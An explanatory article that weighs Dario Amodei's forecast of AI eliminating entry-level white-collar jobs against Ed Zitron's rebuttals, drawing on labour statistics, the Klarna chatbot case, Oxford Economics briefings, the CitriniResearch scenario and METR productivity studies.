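# Ed Zitron's rejection of claims that AI will eliminate white-collar jobs

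## The 2025 forecast of white-collar job losses and the critic who rejected it

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The technology writer and podcaster Ed Zitron rejected the warning the following month. He argued that it had no data behind it, that it helped to sell AI, and that nobody could show workers being replaced at scale. People on both sides of the dispute often confuse the claim that AI is not replacing office workers en masse now with the claim that it will not do so. Evidence for the first claim does not settle the second, because a five-year forecast can still come true if few jobs are lost at first.

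White-collar jobs are office and professional jobs in fields such as law, finance, consulting, administration and software. An entry-level job is one that employers normally fill with someone at the start of a career. AI here mostly means large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text and which produce text and computer code. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on LLMs. An agent is an LLM that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Displacement is the loss of paid work because a machine now does it. It includes hiring that never happens as well as dismissals, so it is hard to count, since employers don't announce vacancies they never open.

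### What Amodei told Axios

Amodei made the forecast in an interview that the American news site Axios published on 28 May 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported it as the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and US unemployment of 10–20%, both within one to five years. It named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk. The phrase about wiping out half the jobs is the reporters' paraphrase. Amodei's quoted words were less specific, describing a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

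Counted from the interview, the window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, wrote for Fortune the same day that the losses could come "within five years". This wording omits the lower bound, so readers can't tell when to start checking the forecast.

In the reasoning behind the forecast, which Axios attributed to "Amodei and others", AI companies keep improving their models until they match or beat people at more and more tasks. The government says little because it fears losing ground to China or alarming workers, and most of the public takes no notice. Then employers see, almost overnight, how much money they could save. They stop creating jobs, stop replacing people who leave, and finally hand existing work to agents. Anthropic's research showed that people at the time used AI mainly for augmentation,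 meaning help with work they still did themselves. Amodei expected use inside companies to shift towards automation, where the AI does the work, in perhaps a couple of years or less.

Axios also cited 6,000 layoffs at Microsoft, 1,500 corporate job cuts at Walmart and 500 at the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike. Only CrowdStrike's cut came with a company statement mentioning AI. Such a statement is weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because managers may prefer blaming AI to giving a less flattering explanation. Blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes is called AI washing. The article includes no calculation that derives the figure of one half from such examples.

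Amodei's first remedy was to warn people. He pointed to the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how different occupations use Claude, and to a council of economic advisers. Axios drew other ideas from its conversations with Anthropic and others, such as teaching workers to use AI alongside their own skills, briefing members of Congress, and job retraining. The most specific was Amodei's "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each paid use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. Axios thought this could raise trillions of dollars, which looks optimistic for any near date. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagined AI, semiconductor and related companies earning a total of about $3 trillion a year, and 3% of that is $90 billion.

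### The size of the numbers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025), the US government's monthly jobs report, put the labour force (everyone in work or looking for it) at 170.51 million people in May 2025. Of these, 7.24 million, or 4.2%, were unemployed. If the labour force stays the same size, Amodei's range corresponds to the following numbers of people.

| Unemployment rate | Unemployed people | Increase on May 2025 |
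|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (May 2025) | 7.2 million | – |
| 10% | 17.1 million | 9.8 million |
| 20% | 34.1 million | 26.9 million |

So the forecast amounts to something between 10 and 27 million more people out of work, and the two ends describe very different countries.

By the same arithmetic, the forecast's upper unemployment figure is hard to reconcile with its figure for entry-level job losses. If all the extra unemployment came from the loss of half the entry-level white-collar jobs, and nobody who lost one found other work, reaching 10% would require about 20 million such jobs to begin with. Reaching 20% would require about 54 million, a third of the 163 million people employed in May 2025. The jobs report does not sort jobs by career stage, so it cannot supply the true number, but entry-level white-collar jobs seem unlikely to make up a third of all employment. Unemployment of 20% would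 therefore require losses among much more senior workers, or a general slump. Axios reported that Amodei feared losses across the professions and "especially" at entry level, so the job-loss and unemployment figures may describe different groups of workers.

The forecast could also prove partly right, with junior jobs disappearing but unemployment staying below Amodei's range. The unemployment rate counts only people who are available for work and, in most cases, have looked for it in the past four weeks. A graduate who gives up looking, or settles for a job in a shop, is not counted as unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the rate at 4.1% in October 2026, far below Amodei's range, but that figure alone does not show what has happened to junior jobs.

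### Automating a task, eliminating a job

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between automating a task and eliminating a job, which the headlines blur. A job is made up of many tasks. A junior lawyer, for example, reviews documents, drafts letters, sits in meetings and answers to a partner when something goes wrong. If software takes over document review, the law firm may eliminate the job, or it may keep the lawyer and take on more cases.

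Which of these happens depends largely on demand. Let *a* be the share of the work that machines do, and suppose that people are as quick as before at the rest. Then:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = (output after ÷ output before) × (1 − *a*)

With *a* at 90%, workers do only the remaining tenth of the work, so each can produce ten times as much. If lower prices lead customers to buy ten times as much, employment stays the same. If they buy only twice as much, four in five jobs disappear. Economists link the first case to the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines raised Britain's total use of coal. At 99% automation, demand must grow a hundredfold to preserve the jobs, and at 100% no growth in demand can preserve them.

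This is why AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is used for, does not by itself predict job loss. It measures something like *a* and leaves out demand. It may also overstate *a*, since a model that passes a test may still fail in an office. Checking this requires deployment evidence, meaning evidence of what AI does inside working organisations. Even by Anthropic's account, complete automation of an occupation looked distant in mid-2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reported that the company's Peter McCrory found that Claude did not handle all the tasks of any job in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations.

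### The forecast in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject under his own name in the January essay, so the paraphrase in Axios did not misrepresent him, but his wording changed. In one passage he recalled predicting that AI could "displace" half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In another he wrote of half of them being "disrupted", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a sentence saying that AI "will disrupt 50%" of them over one to five years. "Will" is firmer than "could", but "disrupt" is much weaker than "wipe out". An analyst whose work changes to checking a model's spreadsheets has had their job disrupted but is still employed, so the forecast of disruption could come true with few people out of work.

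Amodei also complained in the essay that some readers had taken him to mean that AI was already displacing jobs, "which I agree it is likely not". He and Zitron therefore held similar views of the labour market at the time, but disagreed about what would come next. Later coverage mostly overlooked Amodei's concession.

Amodei's argument began from the distinction between tasks and jobs, with farming as his example. Machines first made farmers more productive, then took over whole parts of the work while people did the rest, and eventually did nearly everything. Farm employment collapsed, but workers moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei thought AI might follow the same course but said he would bet "pretty strongly against it", for four reasons. First, AI was improving quickly. In two years models had gone from struggling with a single line of code to writing nearly all the code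 for some engineers. Second, AI affects many kinds of work at once. Junior work in finance, consulting and law calls for similar abilities, so someone shut out of one would normally try another, but AI is arriving in all three together. It may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Third, AI seems to go from weak performance to strong across many fields at once, which threatens people of lower ability in general, and retraining does little for them.

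The fourth reason bears most directly on the formula above. Older machines left some tasks undone, and people earned a living doing them. AI companies look for the tasks their models fail at and train the next model on them, so *a* does not stay at 90%. If that is right, the comfortable case eventually turns into the uncomfortable one. Amodei's firmest examples came from programming, some of it at Anthropic, and he wrote only that the same progression was "starting" in other white-collar work. Applying it to law or consulting is an extrapolation. He replied to the objection that companies adopt technology slowly by saying he had already allowed for it. He expected AI to be capable of most jobs in much less than five years, and the longer window left time for adoption.

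By May Amodei's tone had changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described a briefing in New York on 5 May at which Amodei shared the stage with Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Amodei said that if you automate 90% of the job, everyone does the other 10%, and that part expands to fill the working day. He cited Jevons, and also Amdahl's law, a computer science rule that the slowest component limits the speed of a whole system. In an office the slowest component may be the person who has to approve the work. Fortune presented this as a new narrative, but the 90% example had already appeared in the January essay. Amodei now gave it more weight, though he added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could therefore cause "big disruption".

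Around the start of June, the writer Cal Newport went further than Amodei's remarks, summarising him as now saying that AI would replace large parts of jobs but not the jobs themselves. Amodei's next essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), does not support that summary. In it he saw a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, and thought this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He proposed wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if demand for labour fell permanently, a universal basic income. On a companion page with the same title, Anthropic set out responses to unemployment of about 5%, of 10% and of some unprecedented level, and admitted that it could not say how much displacement to expect. The 10% scenario matched the lower end of the 2025 forecast, but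 Anthropic gave no date for it.

In *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, Jassem (2026) covered Anthropic's outline of three levels of disruption that September, under a headline that put the losses within four years. One in five of all white-collar jobs can't be converted into a share of entry-level jobs, or compared with the forecast of half of them, without knowing how many white-collar jobs are entry-level. In late November, Puri (2026) still reported the five-year warning in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, but now as a threat to "some" entry-level jobs. Amodei has softened and hedged the forecast but has not withdrawn it.

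### What Sam Altman took back

Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, is the other executive constantly cited in this dispute, usually as having admitted he was wrong about a "jobs apocalypse". Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he called OpenAI "roughly right" in its technological predictions and "pretty wrong" about the social and economic effects at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney on 26 May 2026. The Australian news agency AAP reported the same two phrases.

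The popular version combines two remarks by Altman. In the first, which Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) printed in full, he was "delighted to be wrong" because he had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now". In the second, reported in Benzinga's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Not Lead To A Global 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), he doubts that there will be the kind of jobs apocalypse that some other AI companies talk about. Altman admits error only in the first remark, which concerns the pace of job losses up to May 2026 and supports Zitron on the present. The second is a prediction without a number or a date, and Altman's previous prediction on the subject had just failed. His view had not changed much either, since Axios had already cast him as the optimist in its 2025 article. In the same week as Altman's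 remarks, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference at the Vatican that displacement "at very large scale" remained a real possibility.

### Ed Zitron

Zitron came to the subject from outside economics and AI research. The Nation's *Silicon Valley Deserves Your Anger w/ Ed Zitron* (2024) introduces him as host of the podcast Better Offline, writer of the newsletter Where's Your Ed At and chief executive of EZPR, a public relations firm. The newsletter began with 300 readers, according to Molloy's *The Man Calling Bullshit on the AI Boom* (2025). By October 2025 the podcast had reached the top 20 technology shows on Spotify, according to a Wired profile by Tommy Craggs cited in Roush's *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (2025).

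Zitron's attack on the jobs forecast is part of his broader argument that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, is a financial bubble. He has written that he does not think it is "a real industry" and that it would "evaporate" if venture capitalists stopped funding it.

The Wired profile also covered Zitron's business interests. According to Longreads, which recommended the profile, he still works as a publicist, mostly for technology clients, including some AI companies. He does not hide this but seldom discusses it. A publicist with AI clients gains little by calling their industry a sham, so this work does not explain his views, though it makes him an easy target for charges of hypocrisy. His newsletter and podcast do give him an incentive to criticise the industry, because their audience wants to see it get its comeuppance. When the radio programme On the Media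 asked how he could be so certain of a collapse, he answered, "I feel it in my soul." He was talking about the AI bubble; his objections to Amodei's figure are more ordinary, and readers can check them without sharing that feeling.

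## Zitron's reply of June 2025: no data, a motive to exaggerate, no replaced workers

Zitron replied to Amodei in *Sincerity Wins The War*, a long newsletter about the failings of business journalism. He places the Axios interview "a few weeks ago", which dates the newsletter to June 2025. He mainly criticizes reporters who write down what a chief executive says and publish it as news, and the jobs forecast is one of several examples.

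### A number without a source

Zitron asked what data Amodei had used and answered, "Who knows!" The criticism was fair, since Axios printed none. Zitron also accused Business Insider, Fortune and Mashable of repeating Amodei's prediction as fact. Axios was a little less credulous than Zitron suggests. It mentioned critics who accused Amodei of hype, and called it ironic that he had spent the day on stage promoting the technology he was warning about. But it didn't press him on the source of his figure of one half.

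Zitron made an exception for Allison Morrow, whose CNN column (2025) appeared two days after the interview. Morrow wrote that Amodei had cited no research, and she called him a salesman with an interest in making his product look inevitable. She also tested the scenario, which Zitron did not, by asking the labour economist Aaron Sojourner how the economy could grow by 10% while a fifth of people had no work. Sojourner replied that labour productivity, the output from each hour of work, would have to jump by 30%. It grew by only 2–3% in the 1980s and 1990s, when offices were adopting computers.

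If unemployment rises from 4.2% to 20% and the labour force stays the same size, employment falls by about 16%. For output to rise by 10% in the same year, each remaining worker must produce about 32% more (1.10 ÷ 0.835 ≈ 1.32). If the job losses are spread over five years, with 10% growth in each, output per worker must rise by about 14% a year, which is still several times the rate of the computer era. Amodei might answer that AI is a bigger change than the office computer, but he would then need to argue for productivity growth on this scale, which he didn't do in the interview.

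The forecast could still turn out to be right despite these objections. Nobody has data on an event that has not happened yet, but a forecaster can explain a number by estimating which occupations AI will affect, how much of their work it will do, and how quickly employers will adopt it. Amodei gave reasons to expect large losses in a later essay, but they don't explain why the figure should be one half rather than, say, one fifth. Zitron's objection is a good reason not to rely on the number, but a much weaker reason to expect that junior office jobs will survive.

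### The demand for a named firm

Zitron suggested countering the headlines by asking reporters to name a company that had laid off, say, ten people and replaced them with AI. He wanted the reporter to be able to explain what the AI does, how it works, how much of the old work it covers and how the quality compares. He ruled out freelancers who had lost work and companies that announced layoffs with a statement about AI. The test requires evidence of deployment, and excluding company statements guards against AI washing. He then asked for ten such companies, because AI was "apparently replacing half the white collar workforce". That overstated Amodei's claim, which was a forecast about entry-level jobs only.

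Zitron wrote that AI was "absolutely" taking some jobs, and pointed to a June 2024 Wall Street Journal story by Christopher Mims about freelance copy editors and concept artists. But he claimed that little or no research showed this happening at scale, and said he could find no story about a company replacing employees.

Looking for replaced workers is a fair way to check claims about mid-2025. AI companies would love to advertise a customer that had replaced a whole department, so the lack of a well-documented case is some evidence against those claims. But this test can't detect when companies hire fewer people. In the scenario Axios set out, layoffs come last, so a company could be well into it without having laid off anyone.

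Zitron himself quotes an example of this from the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, who wrote that a technology executive's company had stopped hiring software engineers below the middle grade because AI coding tools could do the simpler tasks. Another executive told Roose that one data scientist at his start-up did the kinds of tasks that had needed 75 people at his previous company. Zitron mocked these as anecdotes, and Roose conceded that they did not add up to mass joblessness. Both executives are anonymous, so readers can't check either story. Still, if the first is true, young engineers missed out on jobs in a way that Zitron's test would not count.

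Zitron also acknowledged that some executives might believe the hype and fire people whose work AI can't do, but he expected these companies to hire the workers back once the software failed. Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, is more pessimistic and thinks the forecast gives employers a justification for cuts. An employer who wanted a smaller payroll anyway has no reason to rehire when the chatbot performs poorly, and can pass the extra work to the remaining staff. Merchant (2026), in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, wrote that AI was mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. On this view, people can lose their jobs because of a forecast even if it is wrong about the technology. Those losses would raise unemployment but would not strictly be displacement, because no machine would be doing the work.

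### Whole jobs and parts of jobs

Zitron next asked for a product that could do someone's job, and found none for accountants, doctors, writers or artists. He granted that generative AI could summarise messages and had sped up transcription and translation, though with legal risks when the transcripts or translations are wrong. He conceded most about programming, where he thought the tools had real value for some engineers. AI agents could search a codebase, write files and run tests, with a person watching.

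But he insisted that writing code is not most of a software engineer's job. Carl Brown, a veteran engineer he consulted, objected to a line in Zitron's draft saying that mediocre code was fine if you knew what to look for, because he doubted that programmers can spot bugs by reading. His example was Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. The flaw was a single missing check, and experts looked at the code for more than two years before anyone noticed it. If Brown is right, checking AI's code is difficult, skilled work, and employers who cut the people doing it will run into trouble later. Zitron accepted that AI might affect entry-level engineers "at some point", but saw no proof that it had, or that AI rather than outsourcing was taking the jobs.

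The point about whole jobs is less reassuring than it seems, because employers can cut jobs even if AI does none of them from start to finish. If AI takes over 30% of the work in a department of ten, the employer can cut three jobs unless demand for the department's output grows, and Zitron doesn't discuss demand.

He also told readers to leave out what AI "could" or "will" do and to name only what it does. This is a sensible rule for a reporter describing 2025, but it excludes the subject of a five-year forecast, which is what AI will do. To show that the forecast will fail, Zitron would need to explain why the limits of 2025 models will persist. The closest he comes is Brown's opinion that the tools will probably remain useless for a long time on unusual problems and little-used programming languages, which doesn't cover most office work.

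### Oxford Economics and the graduates

Zitron's main example of flimsy evidence was a briefing on graduate unemployment that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics published the day before the Axios interview. He wrote that its entire proof of AI displacement was a couple of sentences. In the fuller one, also quoted in BigDATAwire's *How AI Is Impacting the Job Market for College Grads* (2025), the firm inferred "some displacement effect" because information companies had adopted AI at a high rate and employment in certain roles had dropped since 2022. This is a correlation, and employers had also hired frantically in 2021 and 2022 and then pulled back, which would produce the same fall.

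Oxford Economics' own summary was fairly cautious. Its *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025) gave the "primary" cause as a structural shift in technology hiring while the supply of workers grew strongly, and reported only "signs" of displacement by AI. Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025) described these signs as "hard evidence". Zitron blamed the press, but Matthew Martin, the economist who wrote the briefing, was partly responsible. He told Axios that his findings were "some of the first evidence", and a few days later told CNN that AI was "definitely displacing" some lower-level jobs.

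Zitron also left out the firm's best evidence. CNN (2025) reported its finding that employment in computer science and mathematics had fallen by 8% since 2022 among people aged 22 to 27, while barely changing for older workers. One would expect this pattern if AI were doing junior work, but a hiring freeze also produces it, because people who already have jobs keep them while newcomers struggle to find one. LinkedIn figures in the same report suggest a hiring freeze is the better explanation. Entry-level hiring was 23% below its level of March 2020, but hiring of all kinds was down 18%, so most of the decline was not specific to beginners. LinkedIn's head of economics, Kory Kantenga, saw no evidence that AI had caused it.

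Seven months later, the firm moved close to Zitron's position on AI's present effect on jobs. Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) found that companies did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. The firm reasoned in part that if AI were doing the work of people who had gone, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, and in general it wasn't. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the firm now thought the rise in US graduate unemployment was "cyclical rather than structural", though it had blamed a structural shift the previous May. That change makes it hard to put much weight on the firm's 2025 inference. The firm added that productivity could change quickly if AI kept developing and many companies adopted it.

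### Klarna's chatbot

Zitron cited Klarna, a Swedish payments company, as an employer that believed the hype about AI and had to hire people back. Klarna is also the closest example in his essay to the named firm he was asking for.

In February 2024 Klarna (2024) announced that its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time agents, which is a measure of workload rather than a count of people who left. It also claimed that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and got an answer in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant, found that it recited the company's help pages and quickly passed him to a person.

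The reversal came in May 2025. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality" and promised that customers could always reach a human. But Klarna had by then taken on only two freelance agents, under a pilot scheme, and a spokesperson said that, apart from such freelancers, it was still not replacing employees who left. Zitron's remark that Klarna "literally just had to" hire people back therefore overstates a modest correction.

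Later figures make Klarna even less useful to him. According to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*, the company reduced its headcount by 47%, from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 by 2025, by freezing hiring and letting people leave. The chatbot cannot account for the whole fall, because the count starts more than a year before its launch. In November 2025, the trade publication Customer Experience Dive reported Siemiatkowski as saying that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Yet quarterly spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million over the year. Active users grew by 32% in the same period, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth, which is a small saving for software said to do the work of 853 people.

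Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called Klarna almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment" and wondered whether the company had managed its savings figures with its stock market listing in mind. She also said that AI "will definitely erode jobs". Fortune (2026) reported in February that Siemiatkowski also expected fewer jobs at Klarna, with the workforce shrinking from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. At that rate, a complete hiring freeze would take Klarna below 2,000 in two years, so it could replace many of those who leave and still meet his forecast.

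Klarna meets some of Zitron's conditions. It is a named company with a described product, a measured workload and a comparison of quality, although nearly all the numbers are its own. It doesn't meet his condition that workers be dismissed, because most of the reduction in staff came from leaving vacancies unfilled. People who would otherwise have joined Klarna in 2024 still missed out on those jobs.

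### Fear as a sales pitch

Zitron believes that the forecasts are meant to raise the value of AI companies and attract investors. He compares the companies to someone who promotes a worthless stock without revealing that he owns it. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since everyone knows that Amodei runs Anthropic. Still, a forecast that alarms workers may appeal to employers and investors. Software that helps an analyst has to compete for the software budget, while software that replaces the analyst can sell for nearly as much as a salary.

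Zitron repeated the charge in February 2026 in *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic*. He wrote that Amodei's predictions "almost always" coincide with fundraising, and listed statements alongside funding news. The table pairs each dated statement with the nearest funding news in his list.

| Amodei's statement | Nearest funding news | Timing of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, 12 October 2024 | Report of a round at $30–40 billion, 23 September | 19 days after |
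| Interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, November 2024 | $4 billion from Amazon, 22 November | About 2 weeks before |
| Cerebral Valley AI Summit, 27 November 2024 | $4 billion from Amazon, 22 November | 5 days after |
| Davos, 21 January 2025 | $1 billion from Google, 22 January | 1 day before |
| Interview with the editor of The Economist, 27 January 2025 | $1 billion from Google, 22 January | 5 days after |
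| Second interview with the same editor, 18 February 2025 | $3.5 billion round, 3 March | 13 days before |
| The podcast Hard Fork, 28 February 2025 | $3.5 billion round, 3 March | 3 days before |

The match could be a coincidence. The list also includes a Forbes report of 5 January about a coming round at $60 billion, which makes five pieces of funding news in just over five months. Nearly two-thirds of the days in that period fall within two weeks of one of them, as do six of the seven statements. If Amodei had spoken on random dates, six or more statements would have fallen that close almost a quarter of the time, and Zitron chose which statements to include. Some of the timing also fits his theory badly. Two statements came days after the money had arrived. The March round valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, close to the figure Forbes had reported eight weeks earlier, so the interviews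 in between did not visibly change the valuation.

The jobs warning does not fit the pattern. It came 86 days after the March funding round and 97 days before Anthropic announced the next one, on 2 September 2025. Amodei may have had a round in mind, since investors negotiate for some time before an announcement, but the dates don't show that he did. Morrow's suspicion has better support. She noted that the warning came days after Anthropic released a major new version of Claude, and that it was pitched to draw attention to the company's work.

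Amodei explained his warnings by saying that the makers of the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He told Axios that sceptics should ask themselves what happens if the warnings are right. He also noted that his proposed tax on AI revenue was not in his economic interest. That is true, but proposing it carried no financial risk when no government was about to pass it. Better evidence against the marketing theory is an essay that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it argued AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which a company trying to spread alarm would be unlikely to publicise. A cynic could reply that reassurance is also marketing once the public has turned hostile, but then no statement from Anthropic could ever count against the theory.

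Amodei's motive matters because his number had little support beyond his word, so it is reasonable to ask what he stood to gain, though his motive, whatever it was, can't make the forecast false.

A speaker's record is a better guide, and Zitron's evidence on Amodei's record was more concrete. By Zitron's account, Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Zitron says that this didn't happen and that Amodei made the same prediction again in January 2026. He calls this lying, though overconfidence would also explain it. Whether the prediction failed, and by how much, depends on whose code one counts, since the share at an AI company may be far higher than at a bank. If coding is the smaller part of an engineer's job, as Zitron insists, even a correct prediction would have been little evidence about employment. A missed deadline is a reason to distrust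 Amodei's dates, but it is weak evidence about what the models would be able to do a year later.

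## 2026: the dispute over what AI can do at work

In January 2026 Zitron went beyond asking for evidence and argued that Amodei would be wrong. He told an interviewer that the current generation of LLMs would not eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs because the models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), by the programmer Dan Luu, later quoted the remark as one of several statements that were obviously false when Zitron made them.

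Readers can check this reason, which makes it more useful than a demand for proof, but it covers only the models of early 2026. For it to hold until the end of the period Amodei's prediction covers, the models would have to stay roughly as they were. Employers would also need to have already got what they can out of them, since a company may take years to reorganise its work around a tool, even one that has stopped improving.

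### A story about 2028

On 22 February CitriniResearch, a firm of investment analysts, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the story, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. CitriniResearch called it "a scenario, not a prediction", but share prices fell that week, and Zitron blamed the essay for a global sell-off. The imagined unemployment rate is just inside Amodei's forecast of 10–20%, so the essay in effect describes how the lower end of that forecast might come about.

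In CitriniResearch's scenario, AI improves, so companies need fewer office workers and lay some off. Those workers spend less. Companies that sell to them lose revenue and buy more AI to protect their profits, which pays for better AI and leads to more layoffs. In an ordinary recession companies cut investment when sales fall, but in this scenario they buy more AI, using money saved on wages. CitriniResearch gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by 14%.

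In the essay, much of the damage never appears in the unemployment rate. One character, a product manager on $180,000 a year, loses her job and ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. She and others like her push down the pay of existing drivers. White-collar workers make up half of employment in the essay and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, so their losses spread to shops, landlords and mortgage lenders. The essay answers the objection that new technology has always created new jobs by arguing, as Amodei did in his January essay, that AI will also be good at the new ones.

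The company's budget does not quite fit the loop, in which the authors wrote that every dollar saved on staff went into AI. The company saves $30 million on wages but spends only $15 million of that on AI. The other $15 million must go to shareholders, to customers through lower prices, or into other investments. Whether demand collapses depends a good deal on what the recipients do with it.

### Two rebuttals

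Zitron replied within days. He complained that the authors never explained what the AI does, who makes it or how it works, and that in their story the models simply get better and people lose their jobs. He was right that they didn't explain the technology, but they did set out an economic mechanism.

Zitron's main target was CitriniResearch's claim that since late 2025 a competent developer using Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, could copy the core of a mid-sized software company's product in weeks. CitriniResearch wrote that a customer facing a $500,000 annual renewal would then wonder whether to build its own version. Zitron called this a lie. He argued that code is only part of what the customer pays for. Someone also has to host the software, keep it running when many people use it at once, protect personal data, pass compliance audits, fix bugs and add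 features. If a company builds its own accounting system and it miscalculates revenue, the company has nobody to sue. He thought such a project would need as many engineers as before, perhaps more.

The arithmetic supports Zitron here. The median American software engineer earned $130,000 in 2024, according to Kelsey Piper in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, so $500,000 pays for fewer than four of them for a year, before hosting and audits. But the essay's most concrete example does not require anyone to build a replacement. A procurement manager tells a supplier that he is talking to OpenAI about replacing its product, and the supplier renews at a 30% discount. Suppliers that lose revenue this way may cut staff even if no customers leave. The threat works only if suppliers believe it, and a supplier that knows the costs Zitron listed could refuse the discount.

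His reply also deals mainly with the software industry. Hosting and compliance audits are obstacles to replacing an accounting system, but a consulting firm that wants AI to draft slides faces neither.

In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities had already attacked the essay using economics rather than the limits of the models (Flight, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) summarised the argument for Fortune in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". Both facts count against the opening of the essay's story, in which layoffs begin in early 2026. But they are weak evidence about later years, and a rise in postings for all engineers could hide a fall in those for beginners.

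Flight also argued that a technology that can improve itself does not spread through the economy at the same speed. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up as costs fall and then levels off. Replacing office workers on the scale of the story would take vastly more computing power, and the extra demand would raise its price. If computing costs more than the worker for a given task, the employer keeps the worker. Zitron's objections fit into the same comparison. An employer saves money by replacing people only if:

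cost of computing + cost of checking the output + cost of the mistakes that get through < wages saved

Flight expected the first term to rise if everyone automated at once, and Zitron thinks the second and third are large. All three can change. According to The Argument, matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, costs about a thousandth of what it did when that model came out. The newest models cost more than that, and companies tend to want them.

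Flight's remaining argument was that higher productivity lowers prices, so people can afford more, and raises profits, which companies spend, invest or distribute. Spending would collapse only if wages disappeared and the owners of AI left their gains idle. This is the same issue as the missing $15 million, and Flight's argument against a crash is the stronger one, but it is less reassuring for workers. The Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong, as Lichtenberg reported, pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when Britain's output per person grew while wages stagnated. If that happened again, total spending could hold up while junior office workers lost their jobs.

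Flight and Zitron opposed the same essay for different reasons. Flight accepted that AI raises productivity and made an argument about demand that would still hold if the models became much better, whereas Zitron's argument depends on the models remaining unreliable.

### How much the models improved

In the same reply, Zitron cited a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who supplied 246 tasks from their own work. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When allowed to, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

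The trial was good evidence about skilled people working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. It also showed how badly users can misjudge what AI does for them, which is a reason for caution about later enthusiastic testimonials. But the tools had changed by the time Zitron cited it. METR began a second study in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster, although both margins of error included a small slowdown. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had kept tasks they did not want to do without AI out of the study.

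METR's measurements of task length are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's largely software tasks, it was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but a gap that large is hard to explain if the models had not improved. Zitron gave his interview about halfway through this period. The improvement since then matters most for the jobs forecast, because his argument depended on the models no longer improving.

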